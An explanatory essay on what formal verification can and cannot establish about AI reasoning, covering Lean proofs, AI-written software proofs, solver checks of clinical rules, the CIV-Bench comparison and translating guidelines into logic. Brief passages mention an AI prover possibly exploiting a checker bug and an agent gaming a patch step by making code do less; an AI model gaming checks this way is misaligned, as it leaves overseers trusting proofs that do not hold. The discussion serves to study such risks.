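# Whether formal methods can verify AI reasoning in healthcare and other high-stakes settings

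## What a machine-checked proof establishes in mathematics and software

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that an object, such as a computer program or a set of rules, has a stated property. Engineers have applied it for decades where a single failure is expensive or dangerous, such as in processor designs, railway signalling and cryptographic code. A formal proof covers every input that falls under the stated property, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries.

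Interest in applying machine-checked proof to artificial intelligence has grown with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These models now contribute to diagnosis, treatment advice, decisions on welfare benefits and scientific research, where a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, so a proof of correctness would be very useful. But a proof can deal only with what someone has written in a formal language, and much of what makes such an answer right exists only in ordinary language, in clinical experience or in the patient's body.

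Calling an AI decision "formally verified" presupposes that someone has stated precisely which property to prove and translated the case faithfully into the formal language. The premises must be true, and the kind of inference must suit the question. What the checker examined must also be linked to what the system does. People have met these conditions most fully in mathematics and software.

### Basic terms

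A specification is a precise formal statement of the property to prove. "For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends without a crash" comes close to being one, once someone has defined "program", "input" and "crash", but "the program is safe" is too vague. Verification, in the strict sense, checks an object against its specification. Validation is a separate check of whether the specification, or the finished system, serves its real purpose. A dosing calculator can pass verification against a table of dose limits and still fail validation because the table is out of date.

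The underlying logical idea is entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. The premises themselves need not be true. For example, "all antibiotics cure influenza" and "amoxicillin is an antibiotic" entail that amoxicillin cures influenza. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is false because antibiotics do not act on viruses.

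Two kinds of tool do most of the checking. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, takes a list of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, together with a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks every step. A checker is sound if it never approves anything that is false by its own rules. Soundness describes only the checker, so a sound checker will still pass the argument about amoxicillin.

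### A dosing rule in a solver

Suppose a hospital writes a dosing rule for an imaginary drug. The rule starts with 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, halves the dose if the patient's kidneys filter less than 30 ml of blood a minute, and finally caps every dose at 600 mg. The pharmacists also want a guarantee that no patient with kidneys this weak receives more than 300 mg.

With w for weight, g for the filtration rate and d for the dose, an engineer could write the rule like this, for weights from 1 to 250 kg and rates from 0 to 200:

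- if g < 30, then d = min(5w, 600)
- if g ≥ 30, then d = min(10w, 600)

The safety property is that if g < 30, then d ≤ 300. To test it, the engineer gives the solver the rule and the opposite of the property, g < 30 and d > 300. The solver then searches for a patient who meets all of these conditions.

For this rule the solver reports "satisfiable" and supplies a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails, such as an 80 kg patient with a filtration rate of 20, whose dose comes to 400 mg. The property fails because the rule halves the dose before capping it, so for patients with weak kidneys the cap has no effect until they weigh more than 120 kg.

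The pharmacists can repair the rule by capping first and halving second, which gives d = min(10w, 600) / 2 when g < 30. On the repaired rule the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no permitted weight and filtration rate lead to a dose above 300 mg. This is entailment again, because no situation makes the rule true and the property false. Anyone can confirm this result by hand, since the capped dose is at most 600 mg and half of that is at most 300 mg. A solver can often still check a system of forty interacting rules and a dozen variables, which nobody could check by hand. On some problems, though, it returns "unknown" or runs out of time, which leaves open whether the property holds.

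The solver also returns "unsatisfiable" when the premises contradict each other. If the engineer mistypes the weight range so that w must be above 250 and below 1, no patient meets the premises and every safety property passes, however absurd. A common precaution is to run the solver on the premises alone and check that the result is "satisfiable". No solver run can settle whether 300 mg is the right limit, whether the weight in the record is in kilograms or pounds, or whether the infusion pump delivers d.

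### Long proofs with short statements

In mathematics, machine checking can handle very large proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with the AI model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

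Nobody had read all 17 million lines in a day, but readers only need to understand the statement being proved. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces its two lines in full. In words, for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definitions used in the statement come from Mathlib, Lean's main community library, where human experts vet contributions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported the same statement as part of a project on this family of functions, long before Alpöge's release, so there is little reason to suspect that anyone tailored it to the proof.

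A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to consider how long a proof is or who wrote it, because the kernel rejects a bad step whether it comes from a person or a language model. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. Claude's first attempts went badly, with agents losing track of the project, but a reader doesn't need to know that to trust the theorem.

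The claim that Lean accepted a proof is weaker than it sounds, especially when an AI wrote the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, responded with four questions to ask before believing such a claim.

The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is supposed to assert that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A proof of it would therefore fail to compile. An expert spots this error at once, but other statements depend on far more code. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture,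 a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for which the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic of these groups. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

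The next step is to check that the code compiles, which is harder than it seems. According to the Xena Project post, Anthropic asked the post's author to look at the code before it published the Fermat proof. The author's computer ran out of memory, and they declined to make any claim until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The remaining two questions are whether the code proves the intended statement, rather than a similar one, and whether the proof is valid. The work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how to answer both. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. Several independent checkers,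 written in different programming languages, then checked the whole proof. One took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but they did not find it invalid.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026 and, according to the Xena Project post, could well have more. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit one. Independent checkers are unlikely to share the same flaw, and two of those that accepted the Riemann proof have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not affect them.

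After all this, very little doubt remains. Mathematics has an advantage here that other fields lack, because its definitions determine its objects. Once the definition of the zeta function is right, there is nothing further in the world that it might misdescribe.

### Proofs about software

A proof about a program needs a mathematical description of the physical machine that runs it. Until recently, it also needed years of expert labour. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about twenty person-years to verify. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem, Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

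The project avoided the job of writing specifications by borrowing tests that already existed. Many open-source projects take part in Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that bombards software with random inputs in the hope of crashing it. For this each project maintains a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, set out how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem:

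1. It compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with an open design. The compiler adds checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes.
2. It combines this program with a formal model of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the specification mechanically. The theorem is that for every input under 64 megabytes the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system does in response.
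3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent runs into a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new specification, and the agent proves that one.

The agent could exploit the last step by patching the program to do less, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited the log of changes. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. Where a harness also checks that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, the proof establishes this as well as the absence of crashes.

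EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget, modelled Linux behaviour and inputs below the size limit, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic also published specifications that it could not prove for some targets. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies to the patched version, so it helps only users who install the patch.

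Lim and colleagues object to borrowing the specification from a fuzzing harness. A harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that series. As an example, they built a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it, with a harness that reads once. The proof for the harness succeeds. Yet if a client opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the code compares each request with the total length instead of the remaining length. Reading a stream in pieces is normal. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that generate every legal order of calls, and they have released such harnesses for 29 libraries. These are harder to prove, since the prover has to reason about call sequences of any length, and the group offers them as open challenges. Their objection seems right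 to me in substance, though it limits what the 239 proofs establish without casting doubt on any of them.

Most desktop computers and servers run on x86 processors, whose instructions are much harder to model than those of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had an AI agent write specifications under human guidance, then proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model. People have to get those 26,000 lines right, which is still a lot to read.

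### What a proof leaves on trust

A proof about software depends on the checker, the statement and its definitions, and the models of the program and the machine. Researchers have found errors in all of these, though not equally often.

Checkers have been the most reliable, and they can be improved further. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, which has itself been proved sound. Its developers still tested it on about 64 million deliberately damaged certificates. It never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the same tests exposed five bugs in an older, unproved checker. Such testing doesn't strengthen the proof, but it checks the proof's assumptions, such as that the compiler translates the code correctly.

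Processor models can be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written largely by AI agents, about the small teaching operating system xv6. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal RISC-V processor model that its own theorems depend on.

The statement being proved is a much weaker point. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write verified programs in Lean. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. A statement can also be provable only because its premise is impossible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, relay a case in which an AI translator had to formalize a deliberately false piece of algebra that began from 3ˣ = 5. The translator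 declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false conclusion became provable, as with the mistyped weight range.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, are just as wary of models of programs. If an AI system reads a program and writes a Lean version of it, any proof applies to the Lean version. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook description of the method from the appendix of the original paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code. One remedy is to run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. According to the Lean website, Amazon's cloud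 division does this for Cedar, its language for access rules, after proving security properties of the model in Lean.

Errors can also remain in the software around the proved part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the unverified support code that every compiled Lean program needs to run.

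An older study suggests that this pattern is general. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems of the kind that keeps data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. In a post to a system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) quoted the paper's finding that the bugs lay in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the thin unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, whereas unverified systems have known bugs. Jones (2017), replying in the same thread, thought the comparison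 unfair because a verified system should be compared with one that received equal effort by other means. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns effort and doesn't change where the bugs were found. Their location matters most to anyone who hopes to verify a medical AI system, because the patient is among the things outside the system that the proof doesn't cover.

### Six things one might verify

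Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The confusion is worse with AI systems, because the term can apply to at least six different objects. The imaginary drug example helps distinguish them.

| Object | A statement one might try to prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | No patient with weak kidneys gets more than 300 mg under the rule | Whether 300 mg is the right limit, and whether anyone follows the rule |
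| Program | The dosing software computes the rule correctly for every input | Whether staff enter the right weight |
| Single answer | 300 mg is the dose that the rule prescribes for this patient | Every other patient |
| Written argument | Each step of the explanation follows from the premises and earlier steps | Whether the premises are true, and whether these steps produced the answer |
| Neural network | Small changes in the input numbers never change the output | Inputs outside the stated range |
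| Capability | The model doses correctly for all the patients it will meet | Unclear, since nobody has a formal description of all those patients |

A guarantee for one of these does not carry over to the next. For the 80 kg patient with a filtration rate of 20, the repaired rule gives a dose of 300 mg. A language model might give the same answer because it applied the rule or because it had memorized 300 mg as the maximum for weak kidneys, and a checker that compares the answer with the rule would accept it either way. For a 50 kg patient with the same kidney function, the rule gives 250 mg. The model that had memorized the maximum would recommend 300 mg again, which is the wrong dose but still satisfies the safety property that the solver proved.

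## Checking medical rules against every possible patient input

An explicit rule set is the easiest thing in medicine to verify. Real clinical rules have more inputs than the two in the imaginary dosing rule, but a solver can still check every combination if each input has a limited range and someone has written the rules out in full. Developers can also use such rules to allow or block actions that a language model proposes. Any proof then verifies only the rules, not the model.

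### Guidelines as logic

Much of the content for such rules already exists in clinical guidelines, which advise doctors how to manage a disease. Guidelines consist largely of "if–then" statements, but the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes them in ordinary language, so they have to be encoded before a computer can run them as rules. According to *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, the older computer-readable formats, such as PROforma, Arden Syntax and GLIF, all require extensive manual work to encode a guideline.

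Once someone has done that work, the formats catch only some kinds of error. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) compared four of the main languages for clinical logic. All four check that a rule is well formed, but none checks whether it relies on the right kind of evidence. The researchers built such a check for rules that sort genetic variants. It rejects, for example, a rule presented as using evidence about a single variant when it uses a measurement of a whole gene.

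A well-formed rule can also contradict itself. In *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019) translated the conditions of seven published example decision-support rules for the solver Z3. The rules were in the format of HL7, a standards body for health data. Z3 checked each one in less than a fifth of a second. One rule applied only to patients who were both 18 or younger and 50 or older, so it could never fire. Its writer presumably meant ages 18 to 50. A rule like this produces no error message, and a hospital might not notice for years that an alert never appears.

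Clinical guidelines also often have gaps. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of attempts to automate guideline work, cites a study in which traditional guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of the theoretically possible patient profiles. In other studies it covers, logic checks found contradictory recommendations, paths that lead nowhere and overlapping medication schedules. Human reviewers had often missed these problems.

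All these checks concern the rules alone. Whether following the rules would help a patient is a harder question, and researchers tried to answer it by automated deduction almost twenty years ago. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008), in *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools*, studied part of a guideline for type 2 diabetes. It has four steps, and a patient moves to the next step whenever the current one fails:

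1. diet
2. one of two oral drugs, a sulfonylurea or a biguanide, depending on body mass index
3. both drugs together
4. insulin, with or without the oral drugs

The guideline doesn't explain why any of these treatments works, so nobody could prove anything about their effects from its text. With a physician's help, the researchers added nine formal statements about the body. One is that a sulfonylurea makes the pancreas release more insulin unless its insulin-producing cells are exhausted. The researchers set three conditions for good treatment. The drugs must not have contradictory effects, the premises must entail that the patient reaches the intended blood glucose level, and no smaller selection of the same drugs may achieve this. One program searched for proofs and another for counterexamples.

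The researchers proved that blood glucose eventually falls for all patients who follow the guideline, although it may fall too low. Step 3 met all three conditions for patients whose insulin-producing cells are nearly exhausted. Step 4 broke the third condition. For patients whose cells are completely exhausted, insulin alone has the same provable effect as insulin with both oral drugs, and one of those drugs, a sulfonylurea, has no working cells left to stimulate.

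This result is less damning than it looks, because the nine statements omit two reasons for combining drugs. Hommersom and colleagues explain that adding a biguanide can reduce insulin injections from two a day to one, and that the combination with a sulfonylurea makes sense if the cells still work a little. The statements also don't allow for a patient in whom a drug fails to work as described, so "all patients" means all patients who fit the nine statements.

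Later work tried to involve doctors more directly. *Formalism for Supporting the Development of Verifiably Safe Medical Guidelines with Statecharts* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses statecharts, which are diagrams of states and transitions that medical staff can read and simulate. The researchers' software translates these diagrams into timed automata, a mathematical form that a checking program can explore exhaustively, and they proved that the translation preserves the diagrams' behaviour. They verified that, in a simplified treatment plan for cardiac arrest, staff use the defibrillator only when the heart rhythm is shockable and breathing is normal, and inject epinephrine only when blood pH is above 7.4 and urine flow is above 12 millilitres a second. When they deliberately changed the 12 to 10 in the diagram, the epinephrine check failed, as it should.

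However, 12 millilitres a second is about 43 litres an hour, while healthy kidneys produce one or two litres of urine a day. If the figure refers to urine production, no patient would receive the drug under this plan. The number may be a units error, and it does no harm in a demonstration. But the check still passes, because the same number appears in both the plan and the property.

### The CIV-Bench comparison

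These studies each examined a handful of rules and did not compare formal verification with other ways of finding mistakes. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (June 2026) makes that comparison using CIV-Bench, which contains 832 synthetic clinical rule sets. Each rule set comes with a safety property; 612 of the sets violate their property and 220 satisfy it.

Some rule sets concern a single visit, such as rules for triage or prescribing. Others describe a course of care over many visits, in which, for example, a patient's need for housing support must stay on record until someone deals with it. A further group of deliberately difficult items, the stress tier, buries one faulty rule among many irrelevant ones or requires arithmetic. Most of the properties fall into four kinds:

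| Kind of property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Something is true in every case | No later rule re-enables a drug that a safety rule has disabled |
| Mutual exclusion | Two things never happen together | The rules never recommend two drugs that are dangerous in combination |
| Monotonicity | A change in one direction never has the opposite effect | Marking a critical measurement as unknown never lowers a patient's urgency |
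| Reachability | A given outcome can, or cannot, occur | No permitted combination of measurements leads to a forbidden drug |

The paper also lists temporal properties, which concern the order of events.

The solver checks an invariant the same way it checked the dosing rule. To check monotonicity, it takes two copies of a patient's data, with one measurement missing from the second, and searches for a case where the second copy gets a lower urgency. For care over several visits, it searches all sequences of events up to a fixed length. It then tries to prove by induction that if the property has held for several steps in a row, it also holds at the next, which would extend the proof to sequences of any length.

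A separate program established the right answers without a solver. It ran each single-visit rule set on every possible input, and for care over time it explored every state the rules can reach. For each violation, it recorded a concrete patient or sequence of events, and running the rules on that case confirmed the violation. For a finite rule set, such an enumeration is itself a proof, so none of these items strictly needed a solver. A solver becomes necessary only when there are too many combinations to try one by one.

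The authors compared the solver with methods developers use in practice. Random testing ran each rule set on 1,000 random patients or event sequences. Two language models also acted as judges. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model available at the time, and the other was Qwen3-8B, a small model the authors ran on their own hardware. Each judge received the rules and the property, with neutral names that gave no hint of the answer, and had to supply a counterexample for any violation.

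| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Wrong verdicts | Mean time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (Z3) | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| Random testing | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 17 | 30.2 s |

The paper calls wrong verdicts "unsound", using the word to count errors rather than to describe how a checker works. Qwen3-8B gave 17 wrong verdicts, all in the stress tier. It raised 11 false alarms and declared 6 violations safe. The paper doesn't count its other four misses as wrong verdicts.

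Random testing found every violation involving up to four conditions or visits, but only 56.5% of those involving six and 35.7% of those involving twelve. Faults that need many conditions to coincide are rare among random patients. If a fault appears only when twelve yes-or-no conditions are all true, and each is true half the time, it affects one random patient in 4,096. A run of 1,000 random patients would miss it 78% of the time. Of the 43 violations that random testing missed, 27 were in the realistic part of the benchmark, and all 27 involved care over several visits.

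Three physicians also examined 30 of the rule sets without computer help. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm, though they often disagreed. They found every violation that involved up to three conditions, but only one of the four that involved six. The solver and the language-model judge found all 20 violations in the same rule sets, and random testing found 18. The exercise tested logic auditing rather than medical skill, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on a committee of doctors to find faults in interacting rules.

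The solver's perfect score is unsurprising because the benchmark uses only yes-or-no values, ordered categories and whole numbers within limits, and a solver can in principle always reach an answer for single-visit rules of this kind. The score mainly tests whether the researchers' code translated the rules into constraints correctly. During the evaluation, they found that the code had briefly recorded a solver timeout as "holds", so a check that had reached no answer was reported as safe. They changed the code to count a timeout as an abstention. They caught the mistake because they had an answer key, which a hospital checking its own rules usually would not have.

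All the authors work for Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One of them, a physician, wrote the safety properties. The team has released the benchmark and code, so other groups can check the comparison, but nobody outside the team chose the properties.

### "And" in place of "or"

The authors also encoded parts of three published guidelines. The simplest comes from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and concerns severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. A patient needs urgent treatment if her systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, stays at 160 or more, or if her diastolic pressure, the lower one, stays at 110 or more. With s and d for the two readings, the rule and its property look like this:

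- correct rule: treat if s ≥ 160 or d ≥ 110
- miswritten rule: treat if s ≥ 160 and d ≥ 110
- property: if s ≥ 160 or d ≥ 110, the patient receives treatment

Under the correct rule, the solver finds no patient who has a severe reading and receives no treatment. Under the miswritten rule, it finds an untreated patient with only one severe reading, such as a woman with a blood pressure of 170 over 95. A tester who tried only patients with two normal or two severe readings would not notice the difference between the rules.

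The example also exposes a weakness. The correct rule and the property contain the same condition, so the proof shows little more than that the two copies match. This is useful if two people wrote the rule and the property independently from the guideline. If one person misread "or" as "and" and wrote both, the solver would prove that the wrong rule satisfies the wrong property. Mistakes in turning text into rules are common enough to need separate study.

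The second guideline, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, covers babies 8 to 60 days old who have a fever but look well. Babies aged 21 days or less must be admitted to hospital, and no baby with a worrying test result may go home. The authors proved that both requirements hold for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results, which matches 53 possible ages times 32 combinations of five yes-or-no findings. When they left out one finding, a high count of a type of white blood cell, the solver found that the faulty rules would send home a 22-day-old baby with a high count. In the third example, they omitted the diastolic blood pressure limit from the rule for a clot-dissolving stroke drug, and the solver found a patient who would receive the drug despite dangerously high blood pressure. The authors introduced all three mistakes deliberately and found no error in the published guidelines.

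### Whether proof adds anything to an accurate judge

The authors expected the solver to detect more violations than the other methods, but GPT-5.5 detected just as many. They argue that the methods differ mainly in the kind of evidence they provide. The solver returns a proof that covers every input, a counterexample that anyone can replay, or a report that it has no answer. A verdict from a judge such as GPT-5.5, however accurate, comes with no guarantee about the rule set in question, so users can trust it only on the basis of the judge's record on other rule sets.

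The argument holds for only one of the two possible verdicts. When GPT-5.5 reported a violation, it also supplied a specific patient or sequence of events as a counterexample. The authors ran the rules on each counterexample and found that all of them were genuine. A genuine counterexample is equally good evidence whatever its source, so the solver and GPT-5.5 produced the same kind of evidence for the 612 violations.

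The difference appears when the verdict is "holds". GPT-5.5 was right about all 220 rule sets that satisfy their property, but a reader can't confirm this from its answers without redoing the work. How far to trust such an answer depends on how similar the new rule set is to those the judge did well on. Qwen3-8B made no mistakes on the realistic rule sets but 17 on the harder ones, so anyone relying on the first result would not have expected the later errors.

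The paper overstates its case in arguing that better models cannot close the gap. It cites theoretical results, such as a proof that every computable language model answers some question incorrectly. Those results concern unrestricted questions, but a finite rule set has a limited number of cases, and the theory does not rule out a future model that judges all such rule sets correctly. A model can also produce the stronger class of evidence itself by writing a proof for a checker to confirm, as Claude did for the open-source libraries.

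The solver's guarantee also rests partly on a track record, because it depends on code that translates rules into constraints, and that code was tested by comparing its results with the answer key. But the code is the same for every rule set, people can read it, and mistakes stay fixed once corrected. That makes it a more solid basis for trust than a judge's past accuracy, although the timeout error shows that the code needs checking too.

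The solver is also faster. At the reported speeds, it would finish the whole benchmark in about 2.5 seconds, compared with about 82 minutes for GPT-5.5. A hospital could therefore recheck all its rules after every edit. Language-model judges still have a role, according to the paper, because much of what makes a reply safe or unsafe is impossible to express as a rule.

### Outside the rule set

A proof about a rule set doesn't establish that the rules are medically right. The properties in CIV-Bench have no exceptions, but *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* acknowledges that real rules about triage and dangerous drugs often do. For example, a specialist may have good reason to prescribe two drugs that a rule forbids in combination. If the property leaves out that exception, the solver will prove that no patient gets the combination, including patients who need it.

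The proof also does not establish that a working system follows the rules. The tests covered constructed rule sets and three guidelines, but no live system. For the proof to apply in a hospital, the software must run the same version of the rules that the solver checked, and nothing may bypass them.

Free text causes the most trouble for AI systems because the rules need definite facts, but patients write in sentences. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured how this affects mental-health chatbots. Two trainee clinical psychologists decided on four rules for a chatbot's replies. For example, a reply to someone in crisis must include a crisis line or emergency number, and no reply may name a drug and give a dose for it. The Z3 solver proved seven properties of the rules, and a separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of the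 16 facts the rules depend on.

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, determines 15 of these facts from the conversation. A text search determines the last one, which is whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. Lyu and colleagues compared this system with the same model used as a judge, where it was given the rules and directly assessed whether a reply broke them.

The verified system and the judge agreed on only 104 of 294 conversations. The judge wrongly flagged 55 of the 65 replies that contained a crisis number as missing one. The verified system can't make this mistake because it checks for the number with a text search. But it raised false crisis alarms in 39 of 81 cases, compared with 23 for the judge, and blocked the reply in 22 of 50 harmless conversations, compared with 4 for the judge. Both missed 2 of 13 real violations.

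Most of the unnecessary blocking happened because the system assumes the more dangerous possibility when the model cannot determine a fact, so it treats an unclear message as a crisis. The researchers chose this policy, and the clinicians agreed to keep it after seeing how much unnecessary blocking it caused. On 500 borderline health questions, the system let only 56 replies through unchanged and added a referral to most of the others. The researchers consider the system unready for real users.

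The system does make mistakes easier to trace, because every verdict lists the rule and facts behind it. This helped the researchers explain why the share of blocked replies on the 500 questions rose from 6% to 16% after they revised both the rules and the questions used to extract facts. When they applied the new rules to the facts the model had extracted before the revision, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. Most of the increase came from the reworded extraction questions, which none of the seven theorems covers.

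## Translating clinical language into logic

Translating a guideline's sentences into formulas used to be slow manual work, but a language model can now produce a first version in seconds. Researchers call this autoformalization. A solver will accept any well-formed formula, even one that misstates the guideline. Any guarantee about the guideline itself therefore depends on translation fidelity, which is whether the formula means the same thing as the original text.

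### One warning, three formulas

Consider a typical drug warning: "avoid in renal impairment unless benefits outweigh risks". Let R stand for "the patient has renal impairment", meaning weak kidneys, B for "the benefits outweigh the risks" and P for "the doctor prescribes the drug". At least three formulas look like reasonable translations:

- Permission: if R and not B, then not P.
- Duty: if R, then P exactly when B.
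- Record: if R and no doctor has recorded a judgement that B, then not P.

If a patient has weak kidneys but the drug would do more good than harm, the duty formula forbids the doctor from choosing a different drug, because it turns permission to prescribe into an obligation. The other two formulas allow that choice. If the doctor prescribes the drug to this patient without writing down a reason, only the record formula forbids it.

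A solver can find both of these cases and so prove that the formulas differ, but it can't establish which formula the warning's writer meant. The letters also hide other choices about meaning. Some doctors would count any filtration rate below 60 ml a minute as renal impairment, and others only rates below 30. "Avoid" is weaker than "never prescribe", and B stands for a judgement that nobody has reduced to measurements.

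### Whether every clinical claim can become a formula

In *Asking the Right Question*, a post on a Stanford website, Miranda (2026) proposes that people check the short statement of a problem and leave the long proof to a machine, since checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Miranda suggests that most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, and sees no reason in principle to exempt feelings, values or relationships. Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

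This division of labour suits Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof of 13 million lines. For clinical rules, a solver can prove a property of a rule set in a few milliseconds, but the statement includes every rule, definition and threshold. Nearly all the work is therefore in the statement, which Miranda leaves to people.

Miranda may still be right that every clinical claim has some formal counterpart. Anyone can replace "renal impairment" with "filtration rate below 30". But doing so settles a question the guideline left open, and the new rule may exclude patients the guideline's writers meant to include. Guidelines also leave out exceptions that any doctor would supply. For example, a warning about long-term use doesn't apply to a single emergency dose.

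Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeClinic* that hospitals define concepts such as sepsis differently, and that the definitions change over time. The same English sentence may therefore need different formulas in different hospitals.

### Amazon's agreement test

Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tries to catch bad translations by making several and comparing them. Businesses use it to check a chatbot's answers against their written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, name healthcare among the industries it could serve, though they did not test it on clinical text. The service works in two stages. The first happens once for each policy:

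1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and turns each passage into variables and logical rules.
2. The software merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines the rules.
3. People can inspect the rules, run test cases and make corrections, though this step is optional.

The second stage happens for every answer:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy's variables.
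2. An SMT solver compares the translations. By default, the system refuses to give a verdict unless all three agree.
3. If they agree, the solver tests whether the policy and the premises entail the conclusion. The system approves the answer only if they do, and otherwise reports what went wrong.

In one demonstration, a senior with $35.40 asked whether that was enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot answered no. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found a counterexample in which the visitor buys discounted credits first and gets in for about $35.34.

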